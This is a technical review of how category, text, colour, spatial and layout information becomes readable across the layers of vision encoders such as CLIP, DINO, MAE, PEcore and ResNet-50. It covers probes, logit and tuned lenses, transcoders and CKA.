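DINO is trained without captions, yet a version with 7 billion parameters showed clear transfer in its deep layers. It also developed a stronger signal for word meaning and a gap between correct words and look-alikes. DINO models with 300 million and 2 billion parameters developed neither, and their word recognition declined in the last layers.

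The two smaller models were trained on the same 2 billion images, so size alone made little difference between them. The 7B model was trained on 8 billion images, and its advantage could come from its size, the additional images or both.

*Reading Between the Layers* doesn't explain how a model without captions could learn the connection. It may learn from web images that contain both an object and its name. If a poster shows a horse above the word "horse", one crop may contain the animal and another the word, and DINO's training rewards similar outputs for the two crops. More images would provide more such pairs.

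Two other DINO models with 2 billion parameters, trained on images selected for containing text, give this idea some support. Light selection kept 50.3% of the images, and heavy selection kept 1.3%, mainly documents, charts and tables. Selecting for text modestly improved transfer and the readout of meaning, although neither model came close to CLIP or the 7B DINO. The selected sets also contained fewer distinct images, which may have limited the gain.

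### Typical colour in grey images

Tests that use printed words favour encoders trained on text. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested a kind of meaning that doesn't require reading. They checked whether a probe can predict from a grey photograph of a banana that bananas are usually yellow.

The experiment used photographs of 708 kinds of objects, each with one of ten typical colours, converted to grey with their brightness evened out. Linear probes learned to predict the typical colour from the averaged patch tokens and were tested on kinds of objects that were not in their training set. For example, a probe had to predict yellow for a banana after training on other yellow things but no bananas. Always guessing the most common colour would give 13.98% accuracy.

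| Encoder | Accuracy at the best layer (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 43.8 | 37.0–50.7 |
| SigLIP | 42.4 | 37.7–47.2 |
| CLIP | 41.5 | 38.4–44.6 |
| MAE | 40.3 | 35.3–45.4 |
| Swin-V2 | 40.2 | 35.8–44.6 |

The intervals overlap widely, so there is no clear ranking. The CLIP encoder has no visible advantage on this test, although it has a large one with printed words. In most models, typical colour became more readable from the early to the middle layers, sometimes before object recognition peaked.

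As a check, Chen and colleagues also converted pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, to grey. A probe could hardly recover the false colour but could still predict the typical one, so the signal is not a trace of the original pixels.

It is less clear that the encoders represent the colour of a particular object. MAE was worse than the others at recognising objects but almost as good at predicting their colours, so much of the colour score may come from broader cues, such as leaf-like textures that suggest green. In about 55% to 65% of cases, the colour predicted from the later layers of the other four encoders matched the typical colour of the object identified by a second probe. This suggests a real but loose link between object and colour.

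The study also compared encoders before and after further training as part of a vision-language model. In two CLIP encoders, this training made object identity much less readable and colour somewhat less so. Both became readable again in the language model's states, and in one case object identity was readable again at the module that connects the encoder to the language model. A SigLIP encoder barely changed. Further training can therefore make a category harder to read with a linear probe even though the encoder still passes that information to the language model.

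### Concept circuits in CLIP, DINO and a supervised model

Probes show what is readable at each layer but not how one layer's content contributes to the next. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) studied these connections in one ViT-B/16 checkpoint each of CLIP, DINO and a supervised classifier. They used cross-layer transcoders, networks that imitate a model's MLPs. A transcoder turns each MLP's input into a few active features, then reproduces the MLP's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones.

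The connection from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$w_{s\to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} d_{s,\ell},\; e_t \Big\rangle$$

where $d_{s,\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ adds to the MLP output of layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the direction that activates $t$, and the sum covers the layers between them. If a fur feature adds (2, 1) in total and a cat feature responds to (1, 1), the connection is 3. Since some features have a large connection but are rarely active together, Chen and colleagues multiply this number by how often both are active. If that is 10% of the time, the final weight is 0.3.

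They tested the connections on 50 ImageNet classes by replacing the ten most strongly connected features for each class with their average values.

| Accuracy (%) | CLIP | DINO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 60 | 76 | 70 |
| Random features averaged out | 66 | 73 | 66 |
| Ten most connected features averaged out | 22 | 62 | 44 |

The drops are much larger than for random features, so the strongest connections do matter to the models, though least in DINO.

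CLIP had dense connections among its deep layers. DINO's strongest connections were between shallow and middle layers, and the supervised model's were mostly between neighbouring layers. In the supervised model, a feature for "cat" appeared in layer 8 (counting from 0), a relative depth of 0.75. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that supervised training develops abstract concepts early, at least for easy classes.

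This seems to contradict Walmer and colleagues, who found category information earlier in DINO's class token than in the supervised model's. Both findings could be right, because the transcoders also use patch tokens, which become informative before the class token in the supervised model. A feature for one class is also weak evidence about categories in general, and people named the feature by looking at the images that activate it.

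CLIP's dense late connections fit the late rise of its transfer and meaning scores. But the comparison uses only one checkpoint per objective, so it can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the training data or other differences between the checkpoints.

### Depth of category readout by model

The table combines these results with the class-head and caption readouts from earlier sections. Where a cell is empty, no measurement seems to exist. The depths mark different points on the curves. "Rises from 0.4" gives the start of an increase, while "high by 0.6 to 0.7" gives its upper end, so CLIP's 0.4 is not evidence that CLIP recognises objects earlier than DINO or MAE. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) found in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* that, in supervised and self-distilled encoders, the depth can also depend on which part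 of a block the probe reads.

| Model | Readout | Token | Relative depth at which category becomes readable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | Own class head | Class token | Right class near the top of the ranking by 0.42, but only about 10% accuracy | *Lab Note* |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | Nearest neighbours | Class token | Sharp rise in the last few blocks | Walmer and colleagues |
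| Supervised ViT-B/16 | Clustering | Averaged patches | Earlier than in the class token | Walmer and colleagues |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | Transcoder feature for "cat" | Class and patch tokens | 0.75 | Chen and colleagues, circuit study |
| CLIP, about 1B | Linear probe | Class token or averaged patches | Rises from 0.4 | *Reading Between the Layers* |
| CLIP, about 1B | Transfer between photographs and words | Class token or averaged patches | After 0.9 | *Reading Between the Layers* |
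| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Nearest neighbours | Class token | Sharp rise in the last few blocks | Walmer and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Trained module and captions, ten classes | Average of all tokens | 77% accuracy at 0.5, 92% at 0.83 | Presta and colleagues |
| CLIP | Own projection and captions | Class token | | |
| DINO, 1B | Linear probe | Class token or averaged patches | High by 0.6 to 0.7 | *Reading Between the Layers* |
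| DINO ViT-B/16 | Nearest neighbours | Class token | Earlier than in CLIP and the supervised model | Walmer and colleagues |
| DINO | Own prototype head | Class token | | |
| MAE, 1B | Linear probe | Class token or averaged patches | High by 0.6 to 0.7 | *Reading Between the Layers* |
| MAE ViT-B/16 | Nearest neighbours | Class token | Highest at 1.0, with 45% accuracy | Walmer and colleagues |
| MAE | Own pixel decoder | Patch tokens | | |

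## Why the most useful layer is often not the last

Most of the category curves in the previous section rise towards the last layer. But for tasks such as detecting objects, estimating depth or reading text, trained readouts often score highest at an earlier layer. The usual explanation is that the last layers convert general features into ones specialised for the training objective, which makes other content harder to extract.

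Late layers can't add information about the image, so a rising curve means some content became easier to extract. A falling curve is harder to interpret because the content may be gone or may only have changed form.

Researchers first noticed performance peaking mid-network in models that generate pixels. As Bolya, Huang and colleagues recount in *Perception Encoder* (2025), networks trained to colour grey photographs classified images better from their middle layers than from their last ones. The same was true of iGPT (2020), which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and AIM (2024), which predicts it patch by patch. Specialisation is a natural explanation, since the last layer of such a model has to produce pixel values, not categories. Kaiming He and colleagues found that a linear probe on a masked autoencoder's encoder does better when the decoder is deeper, which fits the same explanation.

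### Layer sweeps of three large encoders

Bolya and colleagues found such peaks in encoders that don't generate pixels. They compared three frozen models:

- AIMv2-3B, which learned by generating captions
- DINOv2-g, a self-distilled encoder with 40 layers
- PEcore-G, their own contrastive encoder, with 50 layers and 1.9 billion parameters, trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs and then on 22 million captioned videos

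For every task except tracking, a new readout was trained at each layer tested. Classification used a small attention block, language tasks used a projector and a fine-tuned language model, and detection and depth estimation used decoders. Tracking matched each patch of a video frame to the most similar patches in earlier frames and copied their labels.

AIMv2 did best on questions about images, but its scores for tracking, detection and grounding (giving the coordinates of an object described in words) fell towards the last layers. DINOv2 did well on spatial tasks but poorly on reading text, where its score peaked in the middle of the network and fell far by the last layer. PEcore-G's intermediate layers came close to AIMv2 on language tasks and to DINOv2 on spatial ones, but most of these scores fell quickly near the last layer, where grounding was very poor.

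The decline was generally smaller for tasks closer to the model's own training, as the specialisation explanation predicts. The plots rescale each task by its lowest and highest scores, so they can't show whether a drop is large in absolute terms. The study also gives the unscaled scores for three spatial tasks. The layer with the best score is in brackets.

| Encoder | Tracking, best | Tracking, last | Segmentation, best | Segmentation, last | Depth error, best | Depth error, last |
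|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 39.4 (17/24) | 37.1 | 39.4 (19/24) | 38.3 | 0.366 (19/24) | 0.397 |
| AIMv2-3B | 54.7 (13/24) | 29.3 | 41.6 (20/24) | 31.9 | 0.311 (16/24) | 0.326 |
| SigLIP2-so | 51.4 (15/27) | 45.3 | 44.0 (24/27) | 42.9 | 0.306 (25/27) | 0.329 |
| DINOv2-L | 58.7 (23/24) | 58.2 | 47.3 (24/24) | 47.3 | 0.297 (23/24) | 0.308 |
| DINOv2-g | 58.5 (40/40) | 58.5 | 48.7 (37/40) | 48.4 | 0.279 (27/40) | 0.290 |
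| PEcore-G | 56.8 (32/50) | 42.8 | 41.5 (44/50) | 38.6 | 0.249 (39/50) | 0.309 |

AIMv2 loses almost half its tracking score between layer 13 and the last layer, while DINOv2-g loses nothing. The training objectives may explain this difference. DINOv2 has a loss on individual patch tokens at the output, so its last layer has to keep patches distinct. The contrastive loss of CLIP and PEcore-G applies only to a single vector for the whole image.

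The best layer's score is also biased upward because it is picked as the highest of many scores on the same test. If 50 layers were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score would on average be 1.1 points above the mean. That is as large as CLIP-L's gap on segmentation, so this gap is weak evidence of a decline. AIMv2's 25-point gap on tracking is far too large to be due to chance.

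PEcore-G also has no single best layer. Its scores peak at layer 32 for tracking, 39 for depth and 44 for segmentation. Part of this spread may come from the readouts, since a layer's score also depends on the probe, and tracking is the only one of the three tasks that doesn't use a trained probe.

### Document questions from layers 47 and 50

Bolya and colleagues then tested whether the decline persists when the encoder can adapt. They connected PEcore-G to a frozen language model with 3 billion parameters and trained the encoder and a small projector on 20 million samples. The projector took its input from layer 41, 47 or 50. The document score is the average of four benchmarks on documents, charts and diagrams. The captioning score measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100.

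| Layer | Document questions | Other image questions | Captioning | Video questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 75.4 | 112.8 | 53.9 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 76.6 | 115.7 | 54.1 |
| 50 | 56.6 | 76.5 | 116.7 | 53.7 |

Moving the readout from layer 47 to layer 50 lowers the score on document questions by 9.3 points but slightly improves captioning, the task closest to matching images with captions. Scores on other questions hardly change. The last three layers thus seem to affect the reading of text in particular, and an average over all tasks would hide most of this effect.

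Layer 50 may still contain the information about the text, despite the document result. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so fine-tuning could in principle have made the last three layers add nothing, giving the same features as layer 47. The gap shows that this much fine-tuning didn't undo what those layers do, but a longer run might have closed it.

### What the changes to the training recipe test

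To find out where PEcore's intermediate features came from, Bolya and colleagues returned to the models they had trained while developing its recipe. They had started with a plain CLIP ViT-L/14 and made changes cumulatively, training a new model after each one. They then froze these models and trained an object detector on every second layer. The table gives the average zero-shot accuracy on six ImageNet-style test sets, and the effect on detection where the study describes one.

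| Change | Zero-shot accuracy after the change (%) | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 75.3 | – |
| Image resolution rises during training | 75.1 | Large gain, best layer moves deeper |
| Batch size doubled | 76.2 | No gain |
| Different optimiser, higher learning rate | 76.9 | No gain |
| Higher final resolution | 78.3 | Gain |
| Relative position encoding | 79.2 | Gain |
| Attention pooling | 80.1 | Best layer moves deeper, curve changes shape |
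| Stronger image augmentation | 80.8 | Gain |

With all the changes, including a final one that makes features robust to hidden patches, the best layer scored almost 10 points higher on detection than plain CLIP's best layer. The last layer stopped improving after the first change, so testing only that layer would have missed most of the progress.

The same happened as model size increased. In plain CLIP, even the best layer stopped improving at about 300 million parameters. With the new recipe, it kept improving up to the 2-billion-parameter PEcore-G, although that model had a different training schedule. The last layer stagnated under both recipes. Bolya and colleagues suggest that this stagnation may be why earlier work found that contrastive encoders don't improve with size on tasks such as detection.

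The larger batch and the new optimiser helped the model fit the contrastive loss, which raised zero-shot accuracy but did not improve detection. This is direct evidence that a better fit to the objective doesn't necessarily give better general features. Attention pooling moved the best layer deeper, which makes sense if the separate pooling block performs computation that the last layers used to do.

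But all these models used the contrastive loss, so the ablations can't show that this loss causes the decline. The changes were also cumulative, so attention pooling might have had a different effect without the five changes before it. Bolya and colleagues interpret the last six layers of the final ViT-L/14 as a "decoder" that builds the image-level vector, but the experiment only shows that detection peaks six layers before the end. One could test this interpretation by passing every layer's tokens through the model's own pooling head. It would be much stronger if zero-shot accuracy rose mainly in those six layers, just as detection fell.

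### Tokens that collect global information

Bolya and colleagues found a more specific possible cause of the drop in tracking in PEcore-G. Up to layer 32, patches attend mostly to nearby patches. From layer 33, every token attends to a few background tokens, which seem to gather information about the whole image. Tracking peaks at layer 32, just before this change. Tasks with trained decoders can use the gathered information and peak later.

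Global tokens can't be the whole explanation for PEcore-G's drop in tracking performance, though the timing is suggestive. Bolya and colleagues cite earlier work that found these tokens in all modern vision transformers above the Large size, which would include DINOv2-g, yet DINOv2-g tracks best from its last layer. Blocking attention to the global tokens in PEcore-G and repeating the tracking test would show how much of the drop they cause.

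### Changing the objective after pretraining

If the last layers specialise in the training objective, changing the objective should change what they are good for. Bolya and colleagues first tested this by removing PEcore-G's last three layers and training the rest together with a language model, on 70 million samples, to answer questions and describe images. When they repeated the layer sweep on the resulting encoder, the last layer was best for every kind of language task.

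Grounding improved too, although the training data contained no grounding examples. Bolya and colleagues attribute this improvement entirely to features that PEcore-G already had in its intermediate layers. Those features probably helped, but the training could also have created new ones. Giving the same training to an encoder with poor grounding at every layer would help separate the two explanations.

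For spatial tasks, they trained the last layer to reproduce the model's own frozen layer 41. This alone gave good last-layer scores for detection, depth and segmentation, though not for tracking. It is the cleanest test of the explanation because the target came from the same network and only what the last layer was trained to do changed. The last layers can evidently pass on general features when the training objective rewards it.

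To improve tracking, Bolya and colleagues added a second target from SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects. The last layer of the combined model, PEspatial-G, scored 61.5 on tracking and 48.9 on segmentation, compared with 42.8 and 38.6 for PEcore-G. PEcore-G's best layer for segmentation reached only 41.5, so the extra training must have done more than bring hidden features to the output.

### Sensitivity to the layout of an image

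In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can detect that the parts of an image are in the wrong places. They made two scrambled versions of each image that kept its local textures but not its overall arrangement. The test needs no trained probe, because the model's answer is the image whose features differ most from those of the other two. The answer is correct if that image is the original, so random guessing succeeds a third of the time.

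They applied the test to the output of every attention head.

| Model | Sensitivity to layout with increasing depth |
|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H | Rises to almost 100% early, then declines |
| MAE | Stays almost constant |
| CLIP, trained on two billion image-text pairs | Stays high, then falls in the last few layers |
| DINOv2 | Highest in the intermediate layers, slightly lower in the last few |

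These differences fit the specialisation explanation. A classifier can often recognise an object from its parts, while a masked autoencoder has to infer what belongs at each position. But the models also differ in their training data, so the training objective isn't the only possible cause.

Better evidence comes from comparing the same CLIP ViT-L before and after fine-tuning on classification. Fine-tuning lowered its sensitivity to layout mainly in the last layers, as the explanation predicts, and seemed to leave the middle layers unaffected. However, fine-tuning usually changes late layers most, so a control fine-tuned on a different task would be useful.

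A low score doesn't show that supervised models capture the layout and later lose it, as Li and colleagues suggest they do. The test compares whole feature vectors, so a large difference in something else can hide a small but consistent difference in layout. In experiments with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, Li and colleagues set all but the strongest activations in some middle blocks to zero. The final score rose from 69.8 to 94.6 in a model that had masked pretraining and then fine-tuning on labels, and from 62.1 to 88.1 in a purely supervised one. Their description suggests that the weights stayed the same. If so, the networks still had the layout information, but their final features obscured it.

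### Coarse and fine detail

Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, asked how well a linear probe can recover an image's spatial frequencies. Low frequencies correspond to broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies to fine texture and sharp edges. The study divided the frequencies of each grey image into 12 bands and calculated $E_k$, the share of the image's total energy in band $k$. Accessibility is the correlation between the true share and the probe's prediction from a representation $\mathbf{z}$:

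$$\alpha_k(\mathbf{z}) = \mathrm{Corr}\big(E_k,\; \mathbf{w}_k^\top \mathbf{z} + b_k\big)$$

A value of 1 means the prediction follows the true share perfectly, apart from scale. The probes were trained on 8,000 images and tested on 2,000, separately for ImageNet and COCO.

In CLIP ViT-L/14, CLIP ViT-B/32 and DINOv2 ViT-B, average accessibility was lowest right after the patch embedding, highest in the middle of the network, lower after the last block and lower still at the output. The low value at the start is almost entirely due to the method. The probe received the average of the patch embeddings, which depends linearly on the pixels, whereas energy depends on their squares, so a linear probe could hardly have succeeded there, whatever the image contained.

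The fall from the middle to the last block is more informative, because each model used the same kind of token at both points (the class token in CLIP and averaged patches in DINOv2). An image's exact mix of frequencies does little to help match captions, so the fall fits the specialisation explanation. But with only one measurement between the start and the end, we can't tell where the peak is. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the position of that measurement is also unclear, because the text puts it halfway through the network but a table lists block 11, which is near the end of a 12-block model.

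The drop at the output has different causes in CLIP and DINOv2. Kitessa and Zhao found that random projections to the same size lose about as much frequency information as CLIP's learned projection, so the learned projection doesn't seem to remove that information selectively. DINOv2's last step switches from averaged patches to the class token of the same layer, so its drop reflects a difference between tokens rather than depth.

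### Different depth curves from the same objective

The training objective alone doesn't determine the depth at which information becomes readable. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary encoders with encoders that grew during training. A grown encoder starts with four layers and gains four more at intervals, copied from its existing layers, until it reaches its full depth of 24 or 32 layers. "Stacking" copies the last four layers and "LIDAS" copies the central four. Both kinds of encoder end up with the same architecture and train on the same number of images.

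The study trained masked autoencoders and DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, on ImageNet. The table shows last-layer results for the ordinary models and for the growth strategy with the highest probe accuracy.

| Model | Training | Training compute (%) | Linear probe on ImageNet (%) | Segmentation | Depth error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE ViT-L/16 | Ordinary | 100 | 60.28 | 26.29 | 0.639 |
| MAE ViT-L/16 | Grown, Stacking | 79.6 | 63.64 | 27.73 | 0.586 |
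| MAE ViT-H/14 | Ordinary | 100 | 66.25 | 28.76 | 0.589 |
| MAE ViT-H/14 | Grown, LIDAS | 75.2 | 68.05 | 30.18 | 0.569 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | Ordinary | 100 | 83.40 | 44.70 | 0.465 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | Grown, LIDAS | 86.1 | 83.73 | 45.77 | 0.452 |

The choice of strategy matters, since a third one, which copies a middle block of four, lowered the accuracy of MAE ViT-L to 59.59%. The study repeated the readout training with different random seeds but not the pretraining, so small differences such as the 0.33 points for DINOv3 could come from chance variation between pretraining runs.

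Growing the model changed the intermediate layers more than the last one. When each layer had its own readout, the ordinary MAE ViT-L improved mainly in its later layers, while the grown version came close to its final classification and segmentation scores by layers 16 to 18 of 24. In DINOv3, growing also helped most in the early and middle layers, and the advantage narrowed towards the end.

Skipping single layers gave consistent results. In grown models, skipping one of the earliest layers changed the later states more than in ordinary models, and skipping a late layer usually changed them less. So grown models seem to do more of their processing in the early layers, although they are trained with the same objective. When Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained the MAE ViT-L models ten times as long, the layer curves of the grown and ordinary versions became more alike, so a curve can also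 depend on how long the model has trained.

The ordinary masked autoencoder also has no early peak on these tasks. This fits the specialisation explanation, since its separate eight-layer decoder can produce the pixels. Specialisation would also explain why BEiT, which predicts the content of hidden patches without a separate decoder, was the only encoder to peak before the last block in the comparison by Walmer and colleagues.

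### Choosing or combining layers

When the last layer works poorly, the simplest remedy is to test several layers and use the best. Bolya and colleagues did this when they compared encoders as inputs to a language model. They tried up to 12 layers of each encoder and kept the one with the highest average score across four kinds of task. This is fairer than using every encoder's last layer, which would favour encoders trained on tasks similar to those tested. But the same layer is used for every task, and choosing it on the benchmarks inflates its score. Choosing it on separate images would avoid this.

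Combining layers avoids the choice. One way is to learn a weight $w_\ell$ for each layer and add up the states:

$$h = \sum_\ell w_\ell\, h_\ell$$

This adds only one number per layer, but it assumes that each position in the vector means roughly the same thing at every depth. The drift that Belrose and colleagues found in language models gives reason to doubt this, and *Cascade-CLIP* also warns against merging CLIP's layers directly.

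Joining the states end to end requires no such assumption, because the readout can treat each layer differently, but it makes the readout much larger. The 50 layers of PEcore-G have 1,536 numbers each, so one patch would have 76,800 numbers, and a linear classifier for 1,000 classes would have 76.8 million weights instead of 1.5 million. With so many weights, the classifier could easily overfit a small labelled dataset.

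Retraining the last layer, as in PEspatial-G, keeps the readout small but changes the encoder, so any later analysis describes the retrained model. Separate readouts for each layer are better for studying what the original encoder computes at each depth, even if combining layers would be more accurate.

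## Convolutional and hierarchical networks: readout when layer width changes

Adding the states of several layers, or applying the final class head to an earlier layer, requires the layers to have the same width. All blocks of a plain vision transformer have the same width, but the width changes across layers in most convolutional networks and between stages in hierarchical transformers such as Swin.

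### Where ResNet-50's class head fits

A convolutional network slides small learned filters over an image. Its state is a grid of positions with one number per filter, or channel, at each position. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier, has 16 residual blocks, which add updates to their input as transformer layers do. The blocks form four stages with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. After the last block, the model averages each channel over the 7 by 7 grid and multiplies the resulting 2,048 numbers by a class matrix to get 1,000 logits.

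That matrix can't multiply a vector of 1,024 numbers, so the logit lens works only on the three blocks of the last stage, at relative depths of 0.88, 0.94 and 1. In ViT-B/16, it works on all 12 blocks.

Equal width isn't enough for the lens to work. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the lens also assumes earlier layers already store a concept along the direction it will have at the output. The input to the head must also be processed as it is in the full network. ResNet-50 sets negative values to zero after each block and averages over the grid before the head, so a readout has to do both. Some ResNets also apply batch normalisation before the head, which shifts and scales each channel by amounts stored during training for the last block. If a channel averages 2 in the last block but 5 two blocks earlier, subtracting 2 leaves a surplus of 3 for the average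 image, which always favours the same classes. Layer normalisation avoids part of this problem because it recomputes its mean and spread for every state.

An observer can also apply ResNet-50's head separately to each position in the last stage. Because the head is linear, the average of the 49 sets of logits equals the model's own logits. The resulting maps are therefore an exact breakdown of the output, unlike the emoji maps of a vision transformer with a class token. But training constrained only the average, as in transformers with global average pooling, so the label at a single position may be wrong.

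### What has to replace the head in earlier stages

The logit lens could be extended to earlier stages of a ResNet through its shortcut convolutions. When a ResNet enters a new stage, it can't add an update directly to the old state because their widths differ. It first passes the old state through a shortcut convolution, a learned linear map to the new width. One could set all later updates to zero, keep the shortcut convolutions, and apply the head at the end. This would give class scores for all 16 blocks without any training. The scores might be poor, because the model never used the shortcuts without the updates, and where the grid shrinks, the standard shortcut uses only one position in four.

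The alternative is to train a translator that maps the earlier layer to the final width. For the first stage, this takes a matrix with 2,048 rows and 256 columns. Unlike the tuned lens's matrix, it can't start as the identity, so there is no untrained version for comparison. The translator must also learn which directions correspond to the head's classes, and to match the final output it must approximate the effect of 13 or more later blocks. As with vision transformers, it differs from a linear probe mainly in its training target. The Jacobian lens, which has no training target, needs no change, because the derivatives of 2,048 final values with respect to 256 earlier ones form a matrix of the required shape.

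Engineers who want a network to stop early on easy images also need readouts for every stage. *EdgeServing* (2026) attaches a separate classifier after each of the first three stages of ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. If such classifiers are trained together with the network, they push the early stages to produce readable features, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how readable those stages are in an ordinary ResNet.

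### Swin, ConvNeXt and state-space models

Between stages, a Swin transformer joins each two-by-two group of tokens, normalises the result and maps it linearly to one token of twice the previous width. Its head receives the average of the last-stage tokens, so it fits only that stage, as in ResNet-50. Because merging uses all four tokens, a readout that sets later updates to zero would keep every position, which makes Swin a better candidate for this method than ResNet. The decomposition by Balasubramanian and colleagues already works on Swin, since it doesn't need equal widths.

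ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers and also has stages of increasing width. Nobody seems to have published a logit lens for it. The nearest work is *DyCE* (2024), which tests early exits on ResNets and ConvNeXt V2.

State-space models replace attention with a running memory that they update from token to token. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) compares two families of them, VMamba and MambaVision, with vision transformers as encoders for vision-language models. Among encoders trained on ImageNet, VMamba-S scored 59.3 overall and ViT-B scored 51.4. These scores are for whole encoders, and there seems to be no layer-by-layer readout of a state-space vision model. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* found that the tuned lens works on recurrent language models such as Mamba, so the method doesn't require attention. But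 those models keep the same width throughout, so the result doesn't show whether the tuned lens would work in a network whose width changes between stages.

### Linear probes on every block of ResNet-50

Probes can handle changes in layer width because each layer gets its own classifier. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a probe on each block of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They averaged each channel over the spatial grid, so each probe received 256 to 2,048 numbers, depending on the block. The table gives the share of validation images that each probe misclassified.

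| Stage | Channels | Error after each block (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 94, 89, 88 |
| 2 | 512 | 87, 82, 79, 76 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 77, 69, 67, 62, 57, 51 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 41, 39, 31 |

The error falls after every block but one. Alain and Bengio asked whether successive layers keep refining one representation or change it more fundamentally, especially at the three places where the width doubles. The table suggests refinement for most of the network. Of the 63-point fall in error, 53 points occur within stages, where the width is constant. The error hardly moves at the first two changes of width, although the probe has twice as many inputs. It drops substantially only at the last change, from 51% to 41%.

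Early ResNet layers have fewer channels, but this explains little of their probes' error. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* by cutting the early feature maps into patches and flattening each patch, which gave the probes about as many channels as in the final block. Accuracy was only slightly higher than with simple averaging.

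Alain and Bengio also probed Inception v3, a convolutional network whose layers vary much more in size. They gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen features, which was a quarter of the smallest layer but only about 0.2% of a layer with 426,320 features. They acknowledge that they found no simple, fair way to handle this difference. The probes' error again fell smoothly with depth.

However, probe error can fall with depth even in an untrained network. In a small network for handwritten digits, it fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before training, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. Alain and Bengio report no untrained baseline for ResNet-50, where the task is much harder and random layers would probably help less.

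### Residual updates and the gradient of the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the idea of refinement a mathematical form. Let $h_j$ be the state before block $j$ and $F_j(h_j)$ the update that block adds. If the updates are small, the final loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

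The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. An update that points partly the opposite way has a negative dot product with the gradient and lowers the loss. For example, an update of (−0.1, 0) with a gradient of (2, 5) lowers the loss by about 0.2. Training should therefore favour blocks whose updates have a negative cosine with the gradient.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with four networks. ResNet-110, with 54 blocks, and a wide ResNet, with 12 blocks, are standard designs with three stages of increasing width. They built the other two for the study. One has ten blocks with 100 channels and a constant grid, so it has no stages. The other has 30 blocks with 150 channels but shrinks the grid twice.

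The average cosine was negative for every block in all four networks, and more negative in the later blocks. In the two constant-width networks, the first few blocks changed the state most, with updates up to twice as long as the state, and removing the first block ruined the predictions. Removing most of the later blocks had little effect. The early blocks were less critical in the standard networks. Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that the shortcut convolutions form many of the new features there.

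They also applied the final classifier after earlier blocks, a method named the logit lens three years later, and found that accuracy rose very gradually. They could do this only in the last stage, which has 18 of ResNet-110's 54 blocks, because states from earlier stages don't match the classifier's input. This restriction also weakens the link between the theory and the measurements. In the formula, $\mathcal{L}(h_j)$ is the loss from applying the classifier directly to $h_j$. That loss doesn't exist in earlier stages, so the gradient there has to pass through the later blocks.

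The significance of the negative cosines is debatable. Their sign is nearly guaranteed, because a trained network has a low loss and small updates must reduce it on balance. Their size is more informative. For the last block of ResNet-110, the cosine was about −0.1. A state there has 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the alignment is real. But only about 1% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient, and Jastrzębski and colleagues' description of the network as gradient descent on its own states doesn't account for the rest.

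Two further experiments show that the later blocks do similar work but aren't interchangeable. If these blocks repeated one refining step, running the last block more often should help. Twenty extra runs, scaled down to keep the state from exploding, raised accuracy on borderline test images from 43% to 53%. But there were only about 51 such images, so the gain was about five images in 10,000, and the test loss got worse. A second experiment forced most blocks within each stage to share weights, which worked badly until each repetition got its own batch normalisation. With that change, the network had a test error of 6.62% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.13% for the ordinary ResNet-110, which has three times the parameters, and 6.99% for an ordinary network of about the same size.

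Later layers can also replace a correct intermediate prediction with a wrong one. *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) cites 2019 work by Kaya and colleagues on this effect, called "overthinking". Average accuracy can rise steadily across layers while this happens to individual images.

### A similarity score for layers of different width

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers without class names, a head or a trained map. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. Run the same $n$ images through both layers. Let $X$ have one row per image and one column per number in the first layer's state, and let $Y$ do the same for the second layer. After subtracting each column's mean,

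$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. An equivalent calculation makes a table for each layer with the dot product of every pair of images and then computes the cosine between the two tables. Both tables have $n$ rows and $n$ columns, whatever the widths of the layers.

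Suppose three images have the states 1, 0 and −1 in a layer of width one, and (1, 0.5), (0, −1) and (−1, 0.5) in a layer of width two, so that each image's first number is the same in both layers. The entries of $Y^\top X$ are 2 and 0, so the numerator of CKA is 4. The denominator is 2 × 2.5 = 5, which gives a CKA of 0.8.

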